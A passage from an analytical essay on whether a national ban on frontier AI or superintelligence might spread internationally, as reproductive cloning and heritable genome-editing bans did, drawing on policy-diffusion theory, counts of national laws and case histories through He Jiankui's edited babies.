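# Would a National Ban on Frontier AI Development Spread as Reproductive Cloning Bans Did?

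## What it means for a ban to spread from country to country

In February 1997, researchers at the Roslin Institute in Scotland announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult ewe's cell. Many governments later outlawed the same procedure in humans, and some people who want governments to prohibit the most advanced AI treat those laws as a precedent. *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, a 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on the dangers of powerful technologies, states that "Society has hit pause on other technologies with potentially catastrophic effects on society". A footnote gives human cloning and changes to the human germline as examples. If one country's cloning ban led others to pass their own, a national ban on AI development might spread in a similar way.

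The idea matters because several campaigns now start with a national ban. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Miotti (2026) wants the United States to prohibit superintelligence domestically and seek an international agreement, though the precedent Miotti cites is nuclear arms control. A June 2026 commentary from RUSI, a British defence think tank, proposes that the United Kingdom act first and then gather a coalition. Legislators in both countries have introduced bills, as Perrigo (2026) reports in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*. The British government, however, rejects the approach, according to Stan (2026) in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*.

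Critics answer that the cases are too different. Hardly anyone was spending much money on cloning people in 1997, whereas several rich companies are racing to build more capable AI and governments want it for their armed forces. Both sides tend to assume that the cloning bans spread because countries influenced one another, but that historical claim needs its own evidence.

### The technologies

Reproductive cloning means creating a baby that is a genetic copy of an existing or dead person. The usual method is the one that produced Dolly: a technician removes the nucleus from an egg, inserts the nucleus of a body cell from the donor, prompts the egg to divide, and transfers the resulting embryo to a womb. Research cloning starts the same way and stops earlier. Scientists keep the cloned embryo in the laboratory, for study or as a source of stem cells, and no pregnancy follows. (Many texts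 call this therapeutic cloning.)

Cloning to produce children and cloning for research begin with the same steps, so politicians who agree on banning the first can still fail to agree on a law. The New Atlantis' *Part Four*, on American cloning policy, describes three proposals, none of which Congress passed: a Senate bill to ban only cloning to produce children, a 2009 House bill to ban both kinds, and a 2001 attempt at a compromise based on whether someone intended to implant the embryo.

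Heritable genome editing means changing the DNA of an egg, sperm or embryo that is then used for a pregnancy, so that descendants inherit the change. Gene therapy on a patient's body cells is different because the patient's descendants don't inherit its effects.

The AI terms are less precise. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, so the systems it covers change whenever a developer releases a better model. Superintelligence is AI that outperforms humans across most cognitive tasks, but the exact threshold varies between documents. A statement organised by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025 refers to systems that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), omits "essentially". Both call for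 a development prohibition, which is a law that forbids building a kind of system rather than certain uses of it.

People disagree about whether such a law can be written. In a debate on the 2025 statement, The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, the former White House adviser Dean Ball argued that any statutory definition would also cover useful systems, and would in practice ban whichever model comes a generation or two after the current one. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that the law need not define superintelligence. He said regulators could list the harms that society will not accept and leave companies to show that their systems will not cause them. That would be closer to licensing than to a cloning ban, and a foreign legislature copying it would need a regulator as well as the text of the law.

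### Diffusion and convergence

Political scientists use the term policy diffusion when one government's choice changes the chance that another government makes the same choice. Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006), in *Introduction*, the opening article of a set of studies on the spread of free markets and democracy, apply it where a government's decisions are "systematically conditioned by prior policy choices made in other countries". Convergence is a broader term for countries ending up with similar laws, for whatever reason. Gilardi (2012), in *Transnational diffusion*, treats diffusion as a process and convergence as an outcome that may or may not follow from it.

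Suppose two countries both outlaw reproductive cloning in 1998, a few months apart. The second parliament may have acted because the first had, but members of both had read about Dolly, the cloned sheep, and may have been responding to that news. American politicians certainly needed no foreign model. President Clinton declared a moratorium almost at once, and a Michigan congressman proposed a permanent ban with a $5,000 fine, even though MIT Technology Review's *Good-bye Dolly,…* observed at the time that nobody was known to be doing such research. If the second country would have passed its law anyway, the two countries' laws converged, but the ban did not diffuse from one to the other.

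In *Conclusion*, the closing chapter of a related book, Garrett, Dobbin and Simmons call this rival explanation "common stimulus, mediated response". An outside event affects every country, and domestic conditions such as public opinion and the party in power determine how fast and how far each responds. The statistician Francis Galton raised this difficulty in 1889, when he commented on a paper that compared marriage laws across many peoples. He objected that some of them might have taken their customs from a common source, so the paper may have counted copies as independent cases. Researchers still call this Galton's problem.

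A chart of adoptions over time does not show whether countries influenced one another or reacted separately to the same event. When a policy spreads, the number of countries that have it typically follows an S-curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then levelling off as few countries are left to adopt it. Separate reactions to a single event would produce the same curve if a few parliaments acted quickly, most took some years and a few were very slow.

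### Four mechanisms

Simmons and colleagues sort the ways in which one government can influence another into four.

Imitation, usually called emulation in the literature, means adopting a policy because respected or similar countries have it, or because countries have come to be expected to have it. For instance, many developing countries ratified International Labour Organization treaties on welfare rights although they lacked the money to provide the welfare. Researchers test for imitation by checking whether shared religion, shared language or membership of international organisations still predicts adoption after controlling for the other mechanisms.

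Learning means adopting a policy because of evidence about its results or about the danger it addresses. Paraguay's military leaders learned from neighbouring countries that a transition from dictatorship to democracy need not end in mass bloodshed. If governments learn, a policy should spread faster once it has visibly worked. That is hard to test for a ban on something nobody has yet done. Simmons and colleagues add that governments can learn the wrong lesson.

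When a policy spreads through competition, each government adopts or refuses it because of what rivals would gain or lose. After the United States cut its corporate tax rate in 1986, other rich countries cut theirs for fear of losing investors. Competition can also occur without undercutting, and *The Global Diffusion of Public Policies* (Dobbin, Simmons and Garrett, 2007) includes countries that lower their tariffs in the hope that others will reciprocate.

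Coercion occurs when a stronger state or body attaches rewards or penalties to adopting a policy, as the European Union does when it requires applicants to adopt its laws before joining. Anyone who alleges coercion has to identify the powerful party, show that it wanted the policy, and trace how it applied pressure. Gilardi would rather not count coercion as diffusion, because the influence comes from above rather than from equals, but includes it because much of the literature does.

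Garrett and colleagues reviewed studies of tax reform, privatisation, public-sector job cuts, investment treaties, capital controls, democracy and women's rights. They found strong evidence that policies spread through competition and imitation, and little that they spread through coercion or learning. Competition mattered where investors could see directly how a policy affected their returns, as with taxes. It had no effect on the spread of democracy or women's rights. Imitation strongly influenced whether countries ratified the main women's rights treaty, though sceptics point out that a government risks little by signing. Imitation also appeared in economic policy, where countries with more American-trained economists were more likely to privatise.

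When governments did learn, they could be selective. In Chang Kil Lee and David Strang's study of public-sector job cuts, governments acted on evidence that cuts helped the economy and ignored evidence that larger public sectors helped it. The overall ranking also has exceptions. Kristian Gleditsch and Michael Ward traced the spread of democracy largely to the power of neighbouring countries to help or hinder it.

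Nearly all of these policies loosened state control over markets or politics, whereas a prohibition tightens it. The ranking is therefore only a reasonable first guess about cloning and AI. Competition in particular could well work against the spread of a policy that closes an industry instead of attracting one.

### The standard test

To separate diffusion from independent choice, quantitative researchers begin by assuming that each government decides alone, and then check whether adoptions abroad improve the prediction. For a one-time event such as the passing of a ban, the standard tool is a hazard model:

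h_i(t) = h_0(t) · exp(βx_i + ρ Σ_j w_ij · y_j(t−1))

Here h_i(t) is the hazard, roughly the chance that country *i* adopts the ban in year *t* if it has not already done so. The baseline h_0(t) is the part of that chance common to all countries in that year; for cloning, it might jump in 1997 and then fade. x_i contains the country's own traits, such as its wealth or the size of its biotechnology industry, and β measures how strongly each trait affects the hazard. The exponential function, exp, keeps the hazard above zero and makes the influences multiply.

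The rest of the formula concerns other countries, and Σ_j means a sum over every other country *j*. The term y_j(t−1) is 1 if country *j* had a ban by the previous year and 0 otherwise. The weight w_ij measures how closely *i* is linked to *j*. The coefficient ρ measures how much bans in linked countries raise the hazard, or lower it if ρ is negative.

Suppose, for illustration, that a country has four neighbours, each with a weight of one quarter, and that ρ is 1.2. While no neighbour has a ban, the sum is zero and doesn't affect the country's chance of adopting one. Once two neighbours have bans, the sum is 0.5 and exp(1.2 × 0.5) is about 1.8, so a 5 per cent chance of adopting a ban that year rises to about 9 per cent.

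The result depends heavily on the weights, which the researcher chooses. In the simplest scheme, which Gilardi describes, each pair of countries that share a border gets a 1 and every other pair gets a 0. Weights can also be based on a common religion or similar exports. A country that sells coffee to Europe is more likely to sign an investment treaty once other countries that sell coffee to Europe have signed, but is not affected by what countries that sell steel to North America do. In a 2004 study of financial policy in 182 countries, Beth Simmons and Zachary Elkins found that governments tended to follow countries that shared their religion and countries that competed with them for capital.

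A positive ρ still does not prove that countries influenced each other. The baseline absorbs a shock that affects every country equally, but Dolly may have affected some countries more than others. Suppose that strongly religious countries reacted with more alarm, that their parliaments take between one and four years to pass a law, and that the researcher links countries by religion. The slower parliaments will then pass bans after the faster ones, and ρ will be positive even if none of them considered what other countries had done. Adding religion to x_i removes part of this problem, but such controls work only for traits that have been measured, and work properly only if the effects of those traits stay the same from year to year. Researchers often also add a separate constant for each country and for each year, which Gilardi recommends while warning that it is no panacea. Garrett and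 colleagues argue that the opposite mistake is also possible, because a model with no term for other countries' choices can lead researchers to attribute the effects of those choices to domestic causes.

### Signs of real diffusion

The coefficient cannot settle whether diffusion occurred, so researchers also have to examine the history of particular laws. Three signs would count in favour of diffusion, and they are the strongest evidence when they appear together.

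One sign that a ban has spread is that countries adopt it after countries they have links to, and long enough afterward to have known about the earlier law.

Another is that drafters copy the text of a foreign law or cite it as their model. In an extreme case recounted by Gilardi, Venezuela copied Mexico's blacklist of tax havens so closely that its own law referred to the wishes of the Mexican legislature and included Venezuela on the list. Shared wording in cloning laws would suggest copying because drafters had so many alternatives. According to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Cellular reprogramming and bans on reproductive cloning*, existing laws and recommendations refer to the transfer of a cell nucleus, the creation of genetically identical humans, "replication", the transfer of cloned cells to a womb, or asexual reproduction. But a parliament that has already decided to legislate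 may borrow a neighbour's wording merely to save work, in which case the neighbour's law shaped the text but didn't prompt the decision to legislate.

The hardest sign to establish is that the later country would not have acted without the foreign example. Useful evidence would be a bill that failed at first and then passed after another country acted, or a minister who publicly gave the foreign law as the reason. A lack of cloning laboratories in the country is weak evidence, because American politicians quickly proposed bans on research that nobody was known to be doing.

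### Kinds of legal instrument

The number of bans also depends on what counts as a ban, which in the hazard model determines when y_j becomes 1. Statutes, which legislatures pass, bind everyone in the territory, including private companies, and usually carry penalties. Guidelines come from ministries or professional bodies, and their force depends on whether the issuing body can withhold a licence or damage a career.

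A funding rule governs only what public money may pay for. Clinton's moratorium was largely of this type. It barred federal funds for human cloning and asked private laboratories to refrain. A funding rule can also be used to coerce other legislatures, in the sense defined above. The New Atlantis' *Part Five* recommends that the US health department fund no biomedical research in any state that has not prohibited all forms of human cloning, expressly to give states an incentive to legislate.

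A treaty binds the states that ratify it, but in many countries it does not bind laboratories until the legislature passes a law to implement it. If ten countries pass laws to implement the same treaty at different times, they will appear in the data to have followed one another's example, even if each was only carrying out the treaty.

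## How far bans on reproductive cloning spread

In the decade after Dolly, either about three quarters or about one quarter of countries banned reproductive cloning, depending on which set of countries is counted.

In *Variations and voids*, Pattinson and Caulfield (2004) surveyed the 30 countries for which they could get reliable information, and found that 23 had national laws prohibiting reproductive cloning or suspending it for a time. Among the other seven, China and India had ministry rules or research guidelines against it, Portugal had ratified a European treaty, Ireland had a constitutional clause that might apply, and some American states had laws of their own. Luxembourg and Thailand had none of these. No country in the survey permitted reproductive cloning, but while 17 barred research cloning, up to 13 allowed it or might have allowed it.

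Worldwide counts are much lower. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Human Cloning Policies*, an undated web page, puts the number of countries with formal bans at about 46, less than a quarter of the total. In November 2007 a co-author of a United Nations University report said more than 50 countries had bans, according to Live Science's *Ban Cloning or Prepare for Consequences*. The same report found that 140 UN members still had no such law, according to Progress Educational Trust's *UN report calls for worldwide ban on human cloning*. The UN then had 192 members, so about 27 per cent had one.

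The most detailed of these counts is a law-by-law table from September 2008, in the annex to UNESCO's *Report of the Working Group of IBC on Human Cloning* (2008), prepared by the UN cultural agency's bioethics committee. The table marks 50 states and territories as having a ban, but several are doubtful. Hong Kong and Kosovo are not UN members. The table counts Ireland and Ecuador on the basis of constitutional protection of unborn life, Mexico on the basis of its capital's penal code, and Poland without listing any rule on reproductive cloning. It leaves Turkey and Ukraine unmarked, although it lists a prohibition for each. Depending on how such cases are counted, the total could be anywhere from the low forties to the mid-fifties.

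Later authors give no new total. Langlois (2017), in *The global governance of human cloning*, writes that many countries have banned one or both kinds of cloning. The Stanford law professor Henry Greely (2020), in *Human reproductive cloning*, wrote that the laws had hardly changed in two decades and that many countries had never passed one. The largest change since then is probably the criminal law China added in 2021.

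Which countries to count depends on the danger. If the worry is that a fertility doctor will travel to any country that permits cloning, every country without a law is a gap, and 140 countries had no law in 2007. If only a few countries have the necessary laboratories, it matters more whether those countries have bans, and a survey weighted towards countries with active research is the better guide. Few countries can build frontier AI, so the success of an AI ban would depend more on which governments adopted it than on how many did. In 2004 neither the United States nor China, where companies now build most frontier AI, had a national statute against reproductive cloning.

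### Before and after Dolly

A law passed before February 1997 cannot have been a response to Dolly. Pattinson and Caulfield give the date of each country's legislation as it stood in 2004, which allows the following grouping:

| Date of legislation | Countries |
|---|---|
| 1988–1996, before Dolly | Spain, Germany, Sweden, Austria, Iceland |
| 1990, with a further Act in 2001 | United Kingdom |
| 1997, after Dolly | Mexico, Denmark, Peru |
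| 1998–1999 | Switzerland, Finland, Israel |
| 2002–2004 | Australia, Greece, Netherlands, New Zealand, Russia, Belgium, Italy, South Korea, Norway, Canada, France |
| No national legislation | China, India, Ireland, Luxembourg, Portugal, Thailand, United States |

The five earliest bans were part of wider laws on embryos and assisted reproduction. Germany's Embryo Protection Act of 1990, for example, already set a penalty of up to five years in prison for causing an embryo to develop with the same genetic information as another person, living or dead. Some of the other early laws were a poor fit for the method used to create Dolly. Sweden's 1991 law regulated experiments on fertilised eggs, but Dolly's creators had used an unfertilised one. Sweden's parliament closed this gap in 2005.

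In Britain the same gap led to a lawsuit. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 banned one method of cloning, which replaces the nucleus of a cell in an embryo, and required a licence for most other work on embryos outside the body. The Act defined an embryo in terms of fertilisation, but ministers and the licensing authority assumed that it also covered the method used to create Dolly. The Pro-Life Alliance, a pressure group that opposed cloning, went to court to establish that it did not, as *Using a moot to develop students’ understanding of human cloning* recounts. In November 2001 the High Court agreed, which left Britain with no law against cloning a baby.

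Parliament passed the Human Reproductive Cloning Act within three weeks. The Act made it a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to place in a woman an embryo "created otherwise than by fertilisation". The House of Lords, then the highest court, later ruled that the 1990 Act had already covered the method used to create Dolly. A broader statute replaced the emergency Act in 2009. Britain's 2001 ban would appear on a chart of adoptions alongside those of many other countries, but its immediate cause was a domestic court case.

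Counting Britain, 18 of the 23 countries with legislation passed a law after Dolly. They cannot all have been following one another. Mexico, Denmark and Peru legislated within five months of the news, which left little time to study another country's response and draft their own. Argentina, which the survey did not cover, acted even sooner. *Legal and Ethical Approaches to Stem Cell and Cloning Research* (2004), a comparison of policies in Latin America, Asia and Africa, dates the country's presidential decree to 7 March 1997, twelve days after the news broke. France was revising a 1994 law that its courts would probably have applied to cloning anyway, and Britain was responding to a High Court ruling.

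Without those five, 13 countries remain, or 57 per cent of those with legislation. That is a rough upper limit on the share of bans that diffusion after Dolly could explain, and the true share is probably lower, since some of the 13 must have had reasons of their own. (The three countries that acted in 1997 could have borrowed from Germany or Spain, but Dolly explains their timing better.)

Eleven of the laws date from 2002 to 2004. Diffusion could explain this cluster, but so could alarm over recent developments. In 1998 researchers had extracted stem cells from human embryos, which gave laboratories a reason to clone embryos for research. Within a few years the Italian doctor Severino Antinori and the Raelians, a religious movement that believes in extraterrestrials, were announcing plans to clone people. According to *Legal and Ethical Approaches*, Dolly and these projects "galvanized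 the political will of individual countries" to legislate. Greely, however, places most of the bans before the announcements of the early 2000s, which is hard to reconcile with the dates of nearly half the laws in the survey.

Slow parliaments also explain some of the delay. South Korean legislators tried twelve times to pass a bioethics law between 1997, the year Dolly's birth was announced, and March 2003, and the National Assembly approved one that December. The hazard model would count South Korea as a late adopter that acted after many other countries, even though its politicians had been trying since 1997.

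### Evidence of copying

Few of the later laws resemble earlier ones. Pattinson and Caulfield found no two countries with identical rules, and the penalties in UNESCO's table vary widely. Norway's law allows at most three months in prison, while France punishes reproductive cloning as a "crime against the human species" with 30 years in prison and a fine of €7.5 million.

Australia's legislation of 2002 and Singapore's of 2004 are the closest match. Both use the unusual term "human embryo clone" and forbid placing one in the body of a human or an animal. Both also set special rules, in almost the same words, for embryos that come from "a process other than the fertilisation of a human egg". The drafters did not copy everything, since the maximum sentence is ten years in Singapore and 15 in Australia. Australia's wording also resembles that of the British Act of 2001, though drafters in each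 country could have independently chosen similar phrases to describe the method used to clone Dolly the sheep.

Other countries drew on a treaty, the protocol against cloning that the Council of Europe, an organisation of European states, adopted in 1998. Slovakia copied a sentence from it. The country's penal code, quoted in *The Evolution of Legislation in the Field of Medically Assisted Reproduction*, adds the words "in any stage of its formation" to the sentence, which extends the ban to research cloning. But the memorandum that accompanied Greece's law cites the protocol to argue that research cloning remains legal. Neither example shows that one country's ban prompted another's.

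Canada provides the clearest case of a politician citing foreign bans. In February 2004 Senator Morin told a Senate committee that the "immense majority" of countries with recent legislation banned both reproductive and research cloning. Pattinson and Caulfield showed that this was wrong: of the nine laws in their survey from 2002 and 2003, only three clearly banned both, and a fourth, the Dutch one, suspended research cloning. They complained that politicians were too ready to look abroad for support for views they already held. Canada banned both kinds that year, and Morin's mistake does not rule out influence, because a false report about foreign laws can persuade other legislators as well as a true one.

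Neither survey identifies a government that legislated because another had done so. Pattinson and Caulfield also warn that countries with the same ban may have different reasons for it. One parliament may believe cloning always violates human dignity, and another only that it is unsafe for now. Some governments chose temporary bans. Israel's parliament extended its five-year ban to 2009, while Russia's ban lapsed in 2007 and had not been renewed when UNESCO published its table.

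### Why the United States has no federal ban

Almost nobody in the US Congress defended reproductive cloning, but Congress still failed to ban it. *The New Atlantis*'s "Cloning Policy in the United States", whose authors want to ban all human cloning, covers the bills from 1997 to 2013. Most Republicans wanted to prohibit creating cloned embryos for any purpose, while most Democrats wanted to prohibit only transferring them to a womb, so that scientists could still use them for research.

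Each side had a reason to reject the other's bill. To someone who thinks an embryo has a right to life, a law that lets scientists create cloned embryos but forbids implanting them requires the destruction of human beings. Opponents called such proposals "clone-and-kill" bills. Supporters of research thought a total ban would sacrifice possible treatments to prevent reproductive cloning, which a narrower law could prevent just as well.

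In July 2001 the House of Representatives voted 265 to 162 to ban all human cloning, including for research, with 63 Democrats in favour and 19 Republicans against. It passed the bill again in 2003, but the Senate did not vote on it either time. In 2007 the House rejected a bill against reproductive cloning alone by 213 to 204. Many of the members who voted no opposed reproductive cloning but wanted a law that also covered research.

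The Food and Drug Administration partly filled the gap. In a 1998 letter to the boards that review research on human subjects, it asserted that existing law required anyone who wanted to clone a person to ask its permission, and that it would refuse on safety grounds. It took no further action, which left the country with an administrative barrier that Congress had never voted for.

A bill against superintelligence could similarly divide its supporters over research that also produces useful models. A cloning law could at least prohibit one physical act, transferring an embryo to a womb. The equivalent act for AI is less clear.

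State legislatures were quicker. By February 2002, five had banned some or all human cloning (Sonfield 2002, *Not Waiting for Congress to Act*). Michigan (1998) and Virginia (2001) permanently banned the creation of cloned embryos for any purpose. California (1997), Rhode Island (1998) and Louisiana (1999) banned only reproductive cloning, and all three laws were to expire in 2003. UNESCO's 2008 list of 13 states with explicit bans includes California and Rhode Island, so they must have extended or replaced their laws, but it omits Louisiana, whose law had carried penalties of up to ten years in prison and a $10 million fine.

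Alarm again seems to have prompted some of this activity. In November 2001 researchers announced that they had cloned a human embryo. Other scientists dismissed the claim as premature, but by the end of January legislators in 15 states had introduced bills, many more than in previous years. After 2013, The New Atlantis counted seven states that banned all human cloning and ten that banned only reproductive cloning. More than half of the states had no law on the subject, including Oregon, where scientists carried out the first successful human cloning experiments in 2013, producing embryos but no pregnancy.

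### Whether the bans prevented cloning

Lin (2026) confirms in *Legal, ethical and moral dilemma of human cloning* that nobody has yet cloned a person. Many people expected otherwise. Richard Seed, an American physicist who said he would clone a human before governments could forbid it, wrote in 1998: "Cloning is inevitable. If I don't do it, someone else will." The media scholar Dave Karpf noted in 2024 that *WIRED* magazine had run a cover in February 2001 predicting a human clone within 12 months. As late as 2007, Brendan Tobin, a co-author of the United Nations University report, told the news agency IPS that human clones were "absolutely inevitable".

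Karpf compares these failed predictions to claims that advanced AI is inevitable. The comparison is useful to anyone who hears such claims, but it doesn't show that the bans prevented cloning. If the law had been the main obstacle, someone should have produced a clone in one of the 140 countries without a ban, and nobody did. The fertility specialist Panos Zavos said he had tried to clone several women's babies without establishing a pregnancy, according to First Things' *attempts at reproductive cloning ongoing* (2006). The post's author doubted that Zavos had even created real embryos.

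The procedure itself was a major obstacle, as the figures in *The New Atlantis' Ethics, Recent Developments, and the Case for Action* show. Dolly's creators made 277 cloned embryos, but about 90 per cent failed before they could be implanted, and Dolly was the only lamb born. As of 2010, only 1 to 3 per cent of cloned animal embryos transferred to females led to a live birth. Many of the animals that survived were unhealthy. Across a set of studies of cloned cattle, the median share with defects was 44 per cent.

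Primates proved especially difficult to clone. In 2010 a team led by Shoukhrat Mitalipov reported transferring 67 cloned rhesus monkey embryos to ten females. Five became pregnant, but only one fetus developed a detectable heartbeat, and that pregnancy miscarried after 81 days. In 2018 a team in Shanghai produced two healthy macaques from fetal cells by Dolly's method, after transferring 79 embryos to 21 females. At that rate, a doctor trying to produce one cloned baby would need about ten surrogate mothers and would probably see several miscarriages. Langlois notes that most people who defend human cloning in principle still agree that trying it now would be unethical.

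Karpf argues that government policy nonetheless did much to prevent human cloning. Basic research is expensive and private investors avoid it, so President Clinton's refusal to fund human cloning mattered. A university team that cloned a person in secret would also have had to deceive its review board, and everyone on the team would have risked dismissal. On this account, cloning stayed difficult partly because governments withheld money and respectability that might have made it easier.

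Animal research tests that argument, because the bans did not cover farm animals or monkeys. The US National Institutes of Health awarded more than three dozen grants for cloning-related work on non-human primates between 1991 and 2004, but success rates remained very low. The restrictions may have slowed work on human embryos, but they cannot explain why cloning a monkey was so hard.

Technical difficulty is a weaker explanation after 2013, when researchers showed that they could clone human embryos. Greely expected that advance to revive the schemes of the early 2000s. By 2020 he knew of nobody who had since tried to make a cloned baby, and he was most surprised that nobody had even announced a plan to do so.

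One reason is that few people need a clone. Couples who risk passing on a genetic disease can use donated eggs or sperm, or have doctors test embryos before implanting one. Polls consistently found overwhelming opposition to cloning children, so a clinic offering it would have had few customers and a terrible reputation. Infigen, a company whose president said in 2001 that someone had probably already cloned a human, lost a patent dispute in 2003 and closed.

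Scientists also lost much of their interest in research cloning. They had wanted cloned embryos mainly as a source of stem cells that genetically matched a patient. In 2006 and 2007 researchers learned to reprogram ordinary adult cells into a similar state by activating a few genes, with no need for an egg or an embryo. Greely writes that competition from these cells cast doubt on the value of cloned embryos. Laboratories therefore had less reason to practise and improve the technique that a clinic would have needed. (UNESCO's working group worried in 2008 that reprogrammed cells might eventually provide a new route to reproductive cloning, one that many existing laws do not cover.)

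The bans probably deterred some reputable doctors and scientists, but they never had to restrain an activity that worked well and that many people wanted. Frontier AI already works and has paying customers. Reprogrammed cells also gave researchers most of what they had hoped for from cloned embryos, so they lost little by giving up cloning. An AI ban would be easier to keep if more limited systems could provide most of the benefits that companies and governments expect from frontier AI.

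## How far bans on heritable genome editing spread, and whether they hold

More countries formally prohibit heritable genome editing than reproductive cloning. *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues, 2020) examined the rules of 106 countries and found that 75 prohibit it, whereas UNESCO's 2008 table listed about 50 cloning bans. No country expressly permits heritable genome editing. In the Center for Genetics and Society's *New research shows that heritable genome editing is prohibited in most countries*, Marcy Darnovsky concluded that "a global agreement could be within reach".

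But at least half of the 75 prohibitions use wording older than the tool that made editing embryos practical, so the total is weak evidence about whether one country's ban on editing led to another's.

### What the survey counted

Two of the survey's four authors work at the Center for Genetics and Society, an American advocacy organisation, and the other two at Dalhousie University in Canada. They collected statutes, regulations, guidelines, professional codes and treaties, and rated what each country's documents allow. They found documents relevant to editing embryos, eggs or sperm in 96 of the 106 countries, and a policy on using edited embryos to start a pregnancy in 78. Of those 78, 70 prohibit it outright, five (Belgium, Colombia, Italy, Panama and the United Arab Emirates) prohibit it with exceptions, and three have policies that they could not classify.

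The share of countries with a prohibition depends on the denominator:

| Group of countries | Size | Share that prohibit heritable editing |
|---|---|---|
| Those with a policy on heritable editing | 78 | 96% |
| Those with any relevant policy | 96 | 78% |
| All those surveyed | 106 | 71% |
| All states (UN members, the Vatican and Palestine) | 195 | 38% |

The 38 per cent figure is a better measure of how far the ban spread than the 96 per cent that the Center for Genetics and Society's *Assessing the Global Policy Landscape for Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* emphasises and calls a near consensus. Governments rarely write a rule to permit something that nobody offers, so almost any set of rules on an unused technique will consist mainly of prohibitions. The 38 per cent may be slightly low, because the survey did not cover 89 states.

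The survey also used a looser standard than the cloning counts. Its appendix, *Supplementary Appendix Tables SA1-SA6*, quotes each country's documents. India's prohibition comes from research guidelines, Malaysia's from its medical council, and the Vatican's from a statement of Catholic doctrine. For four Caribbean countries, the University of the West Indies' research ethics policy is the only document related to editing, or one of very few, though the survey does not count it as a prohibition. The American rule is a clause in a spending act, and Congress has to renew it every year. It bars the Food and Drug Administration from using its funds to acknowledge any application for a trial that involves a deliberately modified embryo. Counting only statutes with criminal penalties would give a total well below 75.

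Levrier disputed the survey's ratings of France, Mexico and Japan. In *Response to Levrier*, Darnovsky, Hasson and Krahn (2021) answered that they had read and counted the texts in force, without guessing how legislatures or courts might later change them. They complained that Levrier's evidence consisted of a report, unspecified debates in the French parliament and comments on social media.

That defence of the count is fair, but the three ratings rest on very different kinds of rule. French law forbids altering hereditary traits to change a person's descendants, "without prejudice to" research on preventing and treating disease. Mexico allows research on assisted fertilisation only to solve infertility, which implicitly rules out editing. Japan had guidelines for researchers. Removing all three would still leave 72 prohibitions.

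### Editing in the laboratory

Far fewer countries forbid scientists to edit embryos that will never be transferred to a womb. Of the 96 countries with relevant policies, 23 prohibit this research (four of them with exceptions), 11 permit it, six have unclear rules and 56 have no policy on it. The countries that permit it include the United States, China, Britain and Japan, although the US government will not fund it.

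Cloning followed a similar pattern, with wide agreement against cloning a baby but much less against cloning for research. A ban on heritable editing forbids one use of a technique but lets scientists keep improving it. The closest biological equivalent to a ban on AI development is a ban on editing embryos in the laboratory, which several leading scientific powers have declined to adopt.

Supporters of an AI ban could reply that an edited embryo in a dish endangers nobody, while a sufficiently capable AI system might be dangerous before its developer releases it. That would be a good reason to regulate AI development more strictly than embryo research, but it doesn't make bans on editing embryos in the laboratory any more common.

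### Laws older than CRISPR

Many legislators banned heritable genetic changes long before 2012, when researchers turned CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place, into a practical method of gene editing. Earlier methods were slower and less precise.

The survey's appendix lists 29 countries under the Oviedo Convention, a 1997 Council of Europe treaty that forbids changing the genome of a person's descendants. For about a dozen of them, including Hungary, Latvia and Romania, the appendix quotes no other prohibition. Another 13 countries have texts that originated before 2012, from Germany's Embryo Protection Act of 1990 to the Vatican's instruction of 2008. In total, 42 of the 75 prohibitions, or 56 per cent, originated before 2012. The true share is probably higher, since the appendix gives no date for many other laws.

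These early bans caused little controversy among governments. Hildt (2016), in *Human Germline Interventions*, described a broad consensus, at least in Western countries, for banning changes to the human germline. Legislators could agree easily because nobody was ready to offer the procedure and no industry depended on it.

Some of the prohibitions cover editing only by accident. Belarus forbids all use of embryos for research. Benin's 2015 children's code bans every method of assisted reproduction that it does not mention. Neither text suggests that legislators considered genome editing and decided against it.

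Some countries banned heritable editing and cloning together. Australia's ban on heritable changes is a section of its Prohibition of Human Cloning for Reproduction Act of 2002. Switzerland's constitution forbids both in a single sentence, and Israel's temporary law on cloning also covers the use of genetically modified eggs and sperm. Citing cloning and heritable editing as two separate precedents for an AI ban therefore counts some laws twice, a version of Galton's problem (treating related cases as independent).

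Many of the 75 countries already had a suitable prohibition when gene editing arrived, so it is misleading to say that they adopted a ban one after another. Only a handful of the national rules in the appendix date from the years between CRISPR and the first edited babies, among them Thailand's and Benin's laws of 2015, a South Korean clause revised in December 2015, India's guidelines of 2017 and Burundi's health law of 2018. Of these, India's guidelines discuss CRISPR by name.

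Because companies already sell frontier AI, a ban on it could not resemble the early bans, but a ban on superintelligence could if governments passed it before anyone built such a system.

### Borrowed wording

The appendix contains better evidence of copying than the cloning surveys do. Malta's law on altering germline cells closely follows Germany's. Both list the same two offences in the same order, artificially altering the genetic information of such a cell and using the altered cell for fertilisation, and both set a maximum of five years in prison.

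South Africa, Nigeria and Zambia also share a clause in almost the same words. South Africa's National Health Act of 2003 forbids people to "manipulate any genetic material, including genetic material of human gametes, zygotes or embryos", or to engage in "any activity, including nuclear transfer or embryo splitting", for the purpose of cloning a human being. Burundi's law and research guidelines from Congo match each other nearly sentence for sentence, including a rule that genetic manipulation must not "denature the human species". Several European laws, including Bulgaria's and Lithuania's, closely follow the Oviedo Convention.

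Drafters consulted foreign texts, and that shaped what the laws prohibit. But as with the cloning laws, none of the quoted documents records that a foreign ban prompted the decision to legislate.

### He Jiankui and the first edited babies

On 26 November 2018 He Jiankui, a researcher at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, announced that twin girls had been born to a Chinese couple from embryos his team had edited. He had advertised for couples affected by HIV who wanted to have children through IVF. The twins' father had HIV.

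The team used CRISPR on a gene called CCR5, which codes for a protein that HIV commonly uses to enter immune cells. Disabling the gene was supposed to make the children resistant to the virus. There is no proof that it did, as speakers noted at a South African meeting covered in Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026). A third edited child was born later.

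China had already prohibited implanting genetically modified embryos in a human or an animal. The ban was in its 2003 ethical principles for embryonic stem cell research, which also limited the culture of such embryos to 14 days. Another 2003 document barred fertility doctors from using techniques that evidence showed would seriously harm future generations. But both were ministry rules, and China had no criminal offence of implanting an edited embryo.

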